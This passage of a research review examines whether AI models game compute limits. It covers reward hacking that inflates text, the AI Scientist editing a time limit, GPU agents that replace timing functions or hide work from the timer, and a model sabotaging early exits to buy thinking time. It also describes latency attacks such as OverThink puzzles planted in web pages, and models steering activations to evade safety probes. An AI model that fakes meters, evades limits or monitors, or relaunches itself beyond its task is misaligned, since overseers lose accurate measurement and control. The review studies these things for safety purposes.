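The answers grew longer because the scoring model favored long responses, a bias that De Sabbata and colleagues also had to correct for. The experiment did not penalize thinking, so the model had no incentive to move its reasoning into the answer. Zeng and colleagues describe the added text as unnecessary length, not as reasoning. Still, anyone who measured only the thinking tokens would have seen roughly constant compute use while the total rose steeply.

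Their remedy shows how one channel can affect the other. They penalized the gap between the two lengths:

gap = answer length − thinking length

The penalty is zero up to a gap of 512 tokens, then grows steadily to its maximum at 2,048. Zeng and colleagues also penalized long answers directly, with that penalty reaching its maximum at 4,096 tokens. With both penalties, thinking and answers grew longer together at a moderate rate, as the researchers wanted.

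But a model can close the gap by either shortening its answer or lengthening its thinking. For example, a response with a 3,000-token answer and 1,000 tokens of thinking gets close to the full gap penalty. Adding 1,500 tokens of thinking removes that penalty, even if those tokens are worthless. Once an answer exceeds 4,096 tokens, the direct penalty stops growing, so the model can make the answer longer without further penalty if it lengthens its thinking to match.

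Something like this may have happened when the researchers trained a model on open-ended requests alone. Both lengths rose sharply after about 50 updates, despite the penalties, and the researchers stopped the run at around 150. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model inflated its text without substantive reasoning. Both lengths grew gradually when the training data also included maths and science, where only a correct answer earned the main reward.

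None of these experiments tests whether a model will hide reasoning where length isn't penalised. Peng, Wen and Adly and their colleagues all penalise the length of the whole response, so moving a calculation from the thinking to the answer would not reduce the penalty. The direct test would penalise only the thinking tokens. If the answer then grew, and the model became less accurate when the experimenters cut the added text, the reasoning would have moved. Even that could be plain reward hacking, since training would favour responses that happened to do their working in the answer.

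### Dividing a budget among several questions

To benefit from manipulating when it stops, a model would need some sense of where extra compute is most valuable. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with exams in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, the study mentioned at the start that found models respond weakly to points. They gave seven reasoning models sets of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget for each set. The models could see every question and its point value, and were told to maximize their total score. They could answer in any order and skip any question.

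Fan and colleagues then measured how the number of tokens used on each question correlated with its position in the exam, its difficulty and its point value. Correlations range from 0 (no relationship) to 1 or −1 (a perfect one).

| Questions in the exam | Position | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

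The models largely worked through the questions in the order given, using less compute on later ones and almost ignoring how many points each was worth. They did use more on hard questions, but this effect faded as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models react to difficulty while working on a question rather than deciding beforehand to give it more compute.

On exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on an average of only 40% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the newest models in the test, did so on 23% and 29%. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the exam began with hard questions worth few points than when it began with easy questions worth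 many points.

A good strategy favours questions that offer many points for few tokens. To see whether the models did this, Fan and colleagues compared the questions each model worked on with the same number of best-value questions. In the ten-question exams with random points, the overlap was 59%, the same as expected by chance. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%.

Asking the models to plan helped them spread their effort over more questions, but it didn't help them match that effort to points. On the longest exams, the five smaller models worked on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. The correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

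This is fairly strong evidence against strategic skill in these models, at least without training for it. The prompt gave them the budget, the points and the goal, so they didn't have to discover a hidden stopping rule or work against anyone's wishes. They still used much of their compute on whatever came first. When such a model thinks for a very long time about one question, the simplest explanation is that it got stuck and kept going.

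The result is less reassuring about other models, because these seven were not the strongest available and BudgetThinker suggests that training can teach a model to pace itself. Rewarding a model for its total exam score might teach it to ration its thinking much better, which would give it some of the skill that manipulation requires.

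## Do agents evade their time limits, or merely run into them?

The models that took Fan and colleagues' exams could not increase their token budget. An agent that writes and runs code may be able to extend its time limit if the limit is in a file it can edit or depends on a clock its code can interfere with. Researchers have reported apparent cases of both. But agents also reach their limits because they don't stop when they should.

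### The AI Scientist's timer

The best-known case is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The system uses language models to propose ideas in machine learning, run the experiments and write papers about the results. Sakana AI reported that when some experiments took too long and hit the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code run faster.

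The preprint *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that this happened "in some cases" and describes it as bypassing the experimenter's constraints. Neither account gives a count or makes clear whether any experiment ran longer as a result.

Readers who went through the released code raised a serious objection. The AI Scientist repeatedly edits an experiment file, starting from a human-written template, and separate harness code runs the file after each edit. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which the system can't edit. The screenshot Sakana AI published seems to show an edit to the experiment file instead. The edited lines resemble the timing code in the released templates and look nothing like the harness's timer. The released prompts also contain no instruction to leave time limits alone.

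The released templates contain no time limit, though an earlier version may have. If the limit was in the experiment file, the edit could have gained the experiment more time, but the system's job was to change that file. If the limit was in the harness, the edit gained no time. In the screenshot, the system had learned that a run timed out after 7,200 seconds. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the journal version by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the same limit for each experiment. This is weak evidence that the harness stopped the run, since a timer in the experiment file could have used the same number. Outsiders can't settle the question because the released logs don't include the run.

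The main text and methods of the journal version don't mention the episode. The 2024 accounts therefore remain the main evidence, though the omission isn't a retraction. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who include two members of the AI Scientist team, observe in *AI Finds A Way* that stories of surprising AI behaviour mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. This story is supported by a preprint, but not by the files someone would need to check it.

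The system had a written message about the limit and proposed raising the limit so that the experiment could finish. This is closer to the definition of strategic manipulation than anything researchers have found in looped models, where nobody has located a representation of the exit rule. But there is no sign that the system treated the limit as a rule to get around rather than as another bug.

Other runs make the second reading quite plausible. The researchers had forgotten to create an output folder in one template, and in every run that produced a paper from it, the system noticed and fixed the error. A system that edits whatever makes a run fail would make both this welcome repair and the unwelcome one. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and someone had to intervene as the processes multiplied. This used far more compute than anyone intended, but the system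 may simply have misread the statement in its prompt that a certain command would run after each change.

The time limit also applied to the experiment, not to the model's own reasoning. A longer run would have given a small network more time to train without giving the AI Scientist more time to think.

A better test would put the limit in the harness, tell the system plainly that the limit is fixed, and record whether the system still tries to change it. If it did, misunderstanding would be a much weaker explanation.

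### Faking a short runtime

The evidence is much better for a related kind of gaming, in which agents make their code appear faster than it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The reward was

speedup = running time of the reference program / running time of the new program

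A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the benchmark timed only the main queue. In the first attempt at training, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited this by moving work to other queues. The benchmark recorded an 18-fold speedup, although the computation was no faster.

For example, suppose the reference program and the new one both take 10 milliseconds, but the new one does 9 milliseconds of its work on a queue that the timer ignores. Its measured time is 1 millisecond, so it gets credit for a tenfold speedup. Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions weren't enough to prevent this and that the timing method itself had to change. With that change and other safeguards, the trained model's programs had a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

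The model could learn the trick without understanding the timer. Each training prompt contained two earlier programs with their scores, and higher-scoring programs were more likely to appear. Once one program had used a second queue, for whatever reason, and earned a huge score, later attempts could copy it.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA found similar behaviour when they ran agents on all 235 GPU programming problems in their benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*. Automatic checks and a language model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking.

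| What the submitted code did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work where the timer didn't look | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved an earlier result and returned it again | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest group used less precise arithmetic, which is actually faster and doesn't interfere with the clock. Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the results stay accurate enough. Code that returned a saved result also actually finished quickly, but only because the benchmark ran the same task many times. The clearest cases of a false clock reading are the 234 submissions, about 6% of the total, that replaced the timing functions or hid work from the timer. Replacing a timing function by accident is harder than using a second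 queue by accident, because the code has to name the function it replaces.

The two percentages aren't comparable. The 32.8% is a share of the programs a model produced after training had rewarded the exploit, while the 14.5% is a share of everything the agents submitted, including early attempts. The second figure also leaves out any exploits the checks missed.

None of this gave the agents more time to think. Their programs did the same amount of work as before, or less. The agents faked low compute use, which is the opposite of using more compute than the designers intended.

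Faking the meter and running longer are related because a penalty on compute works only if the meter is accurate. If the looped model in the earlier four-step example could make the meter read one step however long it ran, its best stop would move from step three to step four, just as it did when extra steps carried no penalty. A model that could fake its meter would then have a reason to run longer. Graves's networks did both by running for many steps that the penalty barely counted. The GPU agents had no reason to run longer, because a longer computation would not have improved their programs' scores. Their case still shows that a clock needs protection from the code it measures, even when nobody expects that code to tamper with it.

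### Searching on after the source has failed

An agent can also use up its whole budget without gaming anything. Zhang, Wan and colleagues studied this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) by giving agents a search tool that sometimes stopped working. Real tools often fail similarly, by returning text that no longer helps.

The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. An agent could search the collection, look up a keyword, or finish with an answer, and it could take at most eight actions. When the researchers made the source fail, the agent received a paragraph from another question's collection.

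In different cases, the source worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or began to fail at the third result. An agent that always gave up at the first useless result would do badly when the source recovered, and one that never gave up would waste every action when the source didn't recover.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. The original conversation didn't include this exchange, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

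The seven agents were four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Search-R1 (a search agent trained with reinforcement learning), and two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of the five models checked also recognized useful results, calling a paragraph with one of the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.

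The agents rarely acted on these judgments. The table covers questions where the source failed throughout and an agent had judged five results in a row useless.

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions and gave no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 282 of 284 such questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did it on 29 of 65.

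Answering would often have worked, because the models already had some of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered then and at most 7% of the time if they continued, so another search lowered their expected accuracy even before counting the resources it used.

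The agents may have kept searching because they believed it would help, but their own estimates only partly support this. The researchers asked the three smallest models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but the other two made different mistakes, and the models often didn't act on their estimates. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

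### Comparing agents at the same step

It is hard to tell whether an agent stops because of the evidence. When a source fails from the start, useless results accumulate with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action appears to be responding to five failures. The researchers' first measure compared how often agents answered after four or five failures in a row with how often they did so after one or two. This measure had the same problem, and a simulated agent that only followed a clock scored as high as +0.5.

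Their solution, the time-matched contrast, compares different histories at the same step. For example, take two histories with five results each:

- History A: useless, useless, useless, useless, useless
- History B: useless, useful, useless, useless, useless

Both agents have used five actions and have just seen a useless result. In history A the last five results were useless, but in history B only the last three were. The contrast is the probability of answering after A minus the probability after B. Here is how four imaginary agents would score at this step.

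| How the agent decides | Answers after A | Answers after B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at its sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Sometimes answers once it has found something useful | 0% | 40% | −0.4 |

The real measure combines decisions after three, four, five and six results. An agent that waits for five useless results scores zero after three or four, so its overall score is well below 1 (+0.38 in a simulation).

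The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when left alone. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of earlier useful findings from that of accumulating useless judgments. Each additional useless judgment lowered the three smallest models' probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02, so accumulating evidence of failure had almost no effect on them.

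### Telling the agents more

The original prompt left out the limit of eight actions and the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Some of the extra searching might therefore have been reasonable, and the agents might merely have run into a limit they didn't know about. The researchers tested this by adding both facts to the prompt, along with a counter of the actions left.

The three smallest models then did answer, but 51% to 79% of their answers on a failing source came at the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made roughly twice as many tool calls but were right no more often.

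These agents stopped at eight calls when the limit was eight, and the extra searches they made when allowed more gained them nothing. The simplest explanation is that they answered because of the deadline rather than the evidence, so the number of calls alone doesn't show that they were seeking as much compute as they could get. The experiment can't show whether they would have evaded the limit, because they could only search, look up and finish.

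Telling these models they would lose points for continuing had little more effect. The researchers offered one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points for each search or lookup. Waiting from the sixth action to the eighth would lose a model 0.10 points, a substantial amount when it had about a 16% chance of being right. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to the penalty and answered almost every question, but it did so regardless of the evidence.

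Other additions to the prompt also failed to connect the judgments with the decision to stop:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop too early. When the source recovered after three failures, it answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.
- An instruction to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other two open models answered early whatever they had judged.
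- A running count of useless judgments did not make the three smallest models stop on the count.

Perhaps the agents kept searching because leaving the source meant giving up on evidence. The researchers tested this by adding a slower backup search that always worked. The two Qwen3 models usually switched to it at once, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, and it got about 5% of them right.

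More thinking changed the behaviour but didn't fix it. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the failing-source questions from memory, compared with 11% without it. But written reasoning also shortened the search when the source recovered after two failures. In that case, with reasoning still on, the agent answered 47% of questions too early, before seeing a real result.

### Letting the harness stop the agent

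The most effective change took the decision away from the agent. After five useless judgments in a row, the harness removed every action except giving an answer.

The agent's judgment works much like a halting head's output here, and the harness's count works like an exit rule. The unaided agents had an accurate signal, but nothing reliably made them stop in response to it. These are the time-matched comparisons of agents with and without the enforced rule.

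| Model | Unaided | Told the budget | Told the stopping rule | Harness enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The last column is high by design, so the change in success rate is more informative. Averaged over all six kinds of source, success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the open models, and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 40% to 51% when the source failed throughout, but its average gain of 2.2 points could have been chance. Sonnet was the only agent that partly followed the evidence when deciding unaided when to stop. Doubling the budget did not delay answers under the enforced rule.

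The rule isn't always the best way to raise success. Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early, scored 23.7% with the rule, 32.8% when told its budget, and 37.5% with both. The signal also doesn't have to come from the agent, since a crude check of how many words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the agents' own judgments.

The rule's five-failure threshold was also tuned. When the source recovered after exactly five failures, the rule made agents give up just before the useful results arrived. Success fell by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B.

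The main results held on 300 new questions and on a separate fact-checking task. They also held when the failed results were on topic and so harder to dismiss, although the agents' judgments were then less accurate. But all the failures were artificial, and most of the tests used fairly small models. In August, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents in its July security incident rarely gave up on their tasks, even when these appeared impossible.

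### Which of these cases are gaming?

The GPU programs clearly exploited the timer, which is a form of reward hacking, but none of them gave a model more time to think. Their measured times fell without a matching improvement in the real computation, and in CUDA-L1 the reward directly favoured this. The submissions that replaced timing functions come close to manipulating the measuring rule itself.

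The search agents failed to stop, but manipulation is a poor explanation because their extra actions gained them nothing. They also answered by the deadline once they knew about it. An agent could prolong its search under the enforced rule by calling every fifth result useful, which would reset the count. These agents had no reason to try, because nobody had told them the harness was counting.

The AI Scientist tried to change a time limit, but it may have edited a line that it was free to change, or one that had no effect. The original experiment file and prompt would probably show which. Until someone produces them, the edit is weak evidence that an agent will evade a limit it knows to be fixed.

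## Could a model push its own halting signal on purpose?

Ordinary training explains most of the long runs described so far, but some other model might still manipulate its stopping deliberately. Four things would all have to be true:

- The model gains something from extra steps.
- It carries information about the stopping rule.
- It can move the signal that the rule reads.
- The behaviour survives training.

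### What would the model gain?

In next-word training, an extra step can help only by lowering the loss. Suppose one more step would reduce the prediction error by 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.03. If a looped model kept its stopping probability low to run that step, its total loss would rise by 0.02, so training would discourage the behaviour. If the step reduced the error by 0.05 instead, running it would be what the designers wanted. A model therefore benefits from manipulating its halting signal only when the penalty doesn't count the extra step, as with Graves's networks.

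Reinforcement learning on long tasks leaves more room for a model to push its halting signal on purpose. The reward arrives at the end, so extra steps on an early token can help much later, for example by producing a plan that guides the next thousand tokens. If success earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.001, twenty extra steps are worthwhile when they raise the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Someone looking only at the early token might think those steps were wasted. However, the model would have to learn where extra steps help, and the reasoning models that took exams on a shared token budget were poor at this.

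In both cases the model is still earning the reward its designers chose. Its interests differ more from theirs if it has some other goal. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, a post written under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's guidance, considers deceptive programs, which perform well in training to pursue their own objectives later. Such a program needs computation for work that doesn't improve its score, such as planning and checking whether training is over. The post also describes how the program might sabotage its own early stages in an early-exit network to get more "time to think", for example by ignoring a key detail until it has worked out everything else.

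None of the looped models described so far has shown any sign of such a goal. Their possible gain is a lower loss or a higher reward.

### Would a penalty on computation prevent it?

The post's main argument is that deception needs computation, so training that favours programs that compute less should discourage deception. Alignment researchers call this preference for less computation a speed prior.

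A limit on the maximum number of steps can allow scheming that a penalty on the average would discourage. Suppose half of all tasks need two steps and the other half need eight. An honest program that runs only the steps it needs averages five. A deceptive program that spends three extra steps scheming on each easy task averages 6.5, but its maximum is still eight, so a cap of eight steps can't separate the two. A ponder cost, which penalizes every step, can. At 0.01 per step, it makes the deceptive program's average loss 0.015 higher than the honest program's.

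*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* adds that training also tends to favour simple programs, and compares three idealized cases:

- An honest program stores a description of the task's objective and pursues it.
- A fast deceptive program does the same in training, but first checks whether it has been released, for example by looking for the solution to a factoring problem that nobody could solve during training.
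- A simple deceptive program stores only its own goal. On every input, it works out again that it must pass training and what training rewards.

The honest program is slightly faster and simpler than the fast deceptive one because it doesn't need the check. It is faster than the simple deceptive one but more complex, so which of those two training favours depends on how strongly it weighs speed against simplicity. For example, if the honest program takes 200 more bits to describe and the simple deceptive one takes five more steps per input, training favours honesty only if one step counts for more than 40 bits. The post tentatively suggests that storing a fact usually carries a smaller penalty than deriving it again each time, but calls this intuition vague.

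Several objections apply to looped models in particular. A ponder cost counts only steps, so a network with spare capacity in the steps it already runs could use it to plan in parallel without increasing that cost. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* makes the more general point that the "fastest" program depends on the model of computation. For example, one standard problem takes time proportional to N log N on a one-tape Turing machine, but only N on a two-tape machine.

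Memory also weakens the argument, because a program that can store its plans doesn't have to recompute them. A looped language model can reuse information from earlier tokens. If it spent ten extra steps on a plan at the start of a 2,000-token response, its average would rise by only 0.005 steps per token.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also describes a forwarding problem. The fastest program for a varied set of tasks may be one that searches for a suitable algorithm each time. The penalty makes the search fast, but the search may still pick algorithms that are simple and slow. The speed-and-simplicity post quotes a more practical objection from Hubinger. If model size stands in for speed, choosing the fastest model that fits the training data means choosing one that is barely large enough, and such models tend to do particularly badly on new data. A designer who wants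 a useful model may therefore have to accept a weaker speed penalty than the argument needs.

The argument also assumes an accurate meter, so it can't be used to show that halting is safe from manipulation. Sabotaging the early stages would at least increase a loss that scores every step, because the early answers would get worse and the later exit would add to the ponder cost. But if a separate predictor learns from the model's own performance how many steps each task needs, sabotage would teach it to grant too many. The deception post suggests training such a predictor offline for this reason.

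These arguments are about idealized programs, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that many of the arguments lack formal proofs. They give some reason to expect that a step penalty would discourage scheming, but not enough to rely on it.

### Does the model carry information about the stopping rule?

Joint training can shape a looped model's states to suit its halting head without teaching the model to represent the stopping rule. The exit threshold would be particularly hard for Ouro to learn, because people choose it after training. The model would have to read it in a prompt or infer it from experience.

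A looped model would also need to track which step it is on. It applies the same weights at every step, so it can keep the halting signal low at step two and let it rise at step four only if its state differs between those steps in a way it can use. A step counter would be enough, and a network could learn one quite easily.

Language models are not very good at tracking their own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning traces. A model with this weakness would find it hard to time its work against a limit without an external signal of how much it had used, such as the markers in BudgetThinker.

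Models can report some other facts about their internal states. In Anthropic's 2025 introspection study, researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, a task the models hadn't been trained for. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the injection on about 20% of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse.

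*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention on beliefs. The researchers inserted a hidden state encoding an opposing belief, left the text unchanged, and found a causal link between the internal state and the model's report. This is good evidence that the reports don't depend on the text alone. But a model that can sometimes report a concept or belief may still have no information about its halting threshold, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

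### How far can outsiders move the signal?

Attackers have shown that stopping signals can shift a great deal. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers that have early exits. They altered images too slightly for people to notice, but the changes pushed the classifier at each exit towards giving every answer the same probability, so its confidence stayed below the threshold and the image continued to the next exit.

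The DeepSloth attack reduced networks' early-exit scores by 90% to 100%. The score measures how well a network uses its exits, from 0 if it never exits early to nearly 1 if it almost always exits very early. When the first part of a network ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud, the attack made responses take 1.5 to 5 times as long. A single change reused across many images was weaker, reducing the score by 5% to 45%.

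Ordinary attacks, which aim only to cause wrong answers, didn't have this effect. One cut a network's accuracy from 87% to 3% but raised its early-exit figure from 0.83 to 0.93, because the network became confident in wrong answers sooner. An attacker who wants a network to take more steps therefore has to target its stopping signal, not just its answers.

Later attacks adapted the method to other stopping rules. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes SAME, which targets language networks that exit once several classifiers in a row agree. SAME makes neighbouring classifiers disagree, which resets the count of agreements. SlowFormer targets an image model that saves compute by processing only selected patches of each image.

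Researchers had also built inputs, often called sponge examples, that maximize a model's energy use. These tend to spoil the model's output, which makes them easier to notice. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by placing harmless-looking puzzles in web pages or other material that a reasoning model would read while answering someone's question. The model worked on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the original question correctly. Reasoning grew by up to 13, 46 and 12 times on three sets of questions, and by up to 17 times when the puzzles were hidden in files that coding agents read.

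Three reasoning models did not use the most tokens on the puzzles that people find hardest. They spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues also found that newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, which made them more vulnerable to the attack.

In other attacks, the user's own request causes the extra work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one called ReasoningBomb, whose prompts produced outputs averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as normal requests. There seems to be no published attack on the halting head of a looped language model, although a thorough search might find one. Wu and colleagues note that recent looped models use variants of Graves's design and PonderNet, so an attack that worked on one might well work on others.

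These results show that the signal can move, but not that a model could move it for itself. DeepSloth's attackers knew what they wanted to change, and in the main tests they could calculate how each pixel affected every exit. A network processing an image has no comparable way to search for useful changes, and it can't edit its input. The attack does show that some internal states keep the network running. Hong and colleagues also tried variants designed to preserve accuracy, which are closer to what a manipulative model would need in order to gain extra steps without losing the right answer.

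OverThink is even weaker evidence about the halting signal, because the model was responding normally to extra work. A reasoning model writes its own thinking tokens, so it could in principle set itself needless puzzles. But the attack doesn't show a model doing this or gaining anything from it.

### Can a model move the signal itself?

Experiments on activation control are more relevant to this question. A linear halting head, like Ouro's gate, computes a weighted sum of the model's internal state, as do many of the probes that safety researchers use to monitor activations. If a model can change a probe's score while its text stays fixed, it might also be able to change a halting head's output.

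*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrowed neurofeedback from neuroscience, where people see a measure of their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers showed a language model up to 256 sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 calculated from the model's activations. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

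In the explicit version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could only change how it processed that sentence. The models showed control in both versions, but the implicit effect was much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers. They had more control over directions that tracked something meaningful, such as morality, or that explained much of the normal variation in activity. Ji-An and colleagues estimate that the models could selectively control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than the full internal state has. Nobody knows whether a halting head's direction would be one the models could control.

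Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model given labelled examples could succeed without access to its activations. If the examples labelled 1 are all kind sentences, it can just write another kind sentence. So the researchers told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximize an unexplained score, which came from a probe. Of 120 tests on the probe scores and the models' own reports, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction. All effects were below half a standard deviation, and they varied considerably between models and datasets. On the sentiment data, the probe's output rose over the session even when the feedback was random or rewarded the opposite change.

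*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to separate the two explanations. One model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from another model's activations. If access to its own activations helps, a model should move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

When the models wrote freely, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, but they moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Most of the movement seems to come from learning which sentences score well, rather than from pushing their own halting signals on purpose.

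The researchers then fixed the sentence and tested ten models on 42 different scores. Seven showed no control. These are the differences after 30 turns between asking the other three to raise the score and asking them to lower it:

| Model | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |

A change this small could still matter near an exit threshold. Suppose the 100-point scale corresponds to a range of 6 in the halting head's input to σ, and a model lowers its score by 2 points, or 0.12. A per-step stopping probability of 0.54 would fall to 0.51. If the model exits once the cumulative probability of stopping reaches 90%, the total after three steps would drop from 0.903 to 0.882, so the model would run a fourth step. But if the per-step probability began at 0.80, the model would still exit at step two after the same change.

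The direction of control also matters, because a model would have to keep the stopping score low to get more steps. When Baldelli and colleagues tested safety monitors with sentences that the monitors would flag, no model lowered the score as instructed, on average across the six monitors. Qwen3.5-27B could only raise it, by about one point. Letting the models reason first didn't produce any lasting control.

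Models do better when the instruction names what to change. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adapted a task from Anthropic's introspection study. In this task, a model copies a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the original study, promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction, so this control can respond to incentives.

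Kowalski and colleagues tested 25 models and combined six measures of control into a score from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Nearly all could adjust how strongly they represented the word when given a number from 1 to 4. Gemma 3 27B kept most of this control while factoring polynomials, even at levels where it got many answers wrong. Being able to set a signal's strength would help a model hold it just below a threshold.

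Telling models not to think about the word generally returned its representation to the normal level, not below it. Even so, linear probes with a 1% false-alarm rate caught only 5% to 21% of these trials in nine models. They may have missed little, though, because a model that isn't thinking about the word has no such thought to detect. A looped model gaming its halting mechanism would have to keep working while suppressing the signal that normally accompanies finishing.

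No model could confine the change to a layer chosen by the researchers. This suggests that precise control at one step of a looped model would be difficult, though layers and repeated steps are different. Larger models weren't consistently better, and within most model families the newer ones scored lower. In two series of Olmo models, the score rose during training from 0.09–0.23 to about 0.4, although nobody had trained them for this ability.

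For halting, the neurofeedback results are probably the better guide, because a looped model doesn't normally have a description of what its halting head reads. They suggest that today's open models have very little of the control this would require. But all these experiments used frozen models, and training can change internal states much more than instructions can. Baldelli and colleagues cite work by McGuinness and colleagues in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors that weren't used in training.

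### Would the behaviour survive training?

Suppose a looped model learned to shift its state so that the halting head's output fell. A linear head, like Graves's halting unit, computes σ(w·s + b) from the state s, with learned weights w and b. Adding a shift d to the state changes the number inside σ by w·d. For example, if w·d is −1 on every input, a stopping probability of 0.73 falls to 0.50. A head that is still training can cancel this by raising b by 1. If the shift occurs only on some inputs, the head may be able to adjust w instead, provided something else in the state distinguishes those inputs.

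Training pushes the head to correct the shift only if the loss penalizes the extra steps. Without a penalty, the feedback described earlier can draw the head towards maximum depth anyway when late steps predict slightly better.

Sabotage of the early answers is harder to correct in this way. If the answer at step one really is worse, continuing is the correct decision, so the penalty for sabotage has to come from the prediction error at step one. PonderNet's loss weights that error by the probability of stopping there. With a probability of 0.5, raising the first answer's error by 0.2 adds 0.10 to the loss. With a probability of 0.02, it adds only 0.004. Sabotage therefore adds less to the loss as the head becomes less likely to stop early. Early answers can also get worse simply because they get little weight in training, so poor early answers alone wouldn't identify sabotage.

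A frozen head can't correct anything. Whether that makes it safer depends on whether the model is still learning:

| Model | Head | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | The model can shift its states, and the head can adapt if extra steps carry a penalty |
| Frozen | Training | The model can't learn to manipulate the head, though earlier training may have left misleading states |
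| Training | Frozen | The model can learn states that keep the head's output low, and the head can't respond |
| Frozen | Frozen | Only control within a single run remains |

Training a predictor offline, as the deception post recommends, prevents the model from influencing the predictor during the predictor's training. But if the model then continues training while that predictor controls how many steps it takes, the model can learn to exploit the predictor, which no longer changes. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze the model as well, or keep refitting the predictor on independent measurements of how much the extra steps help.

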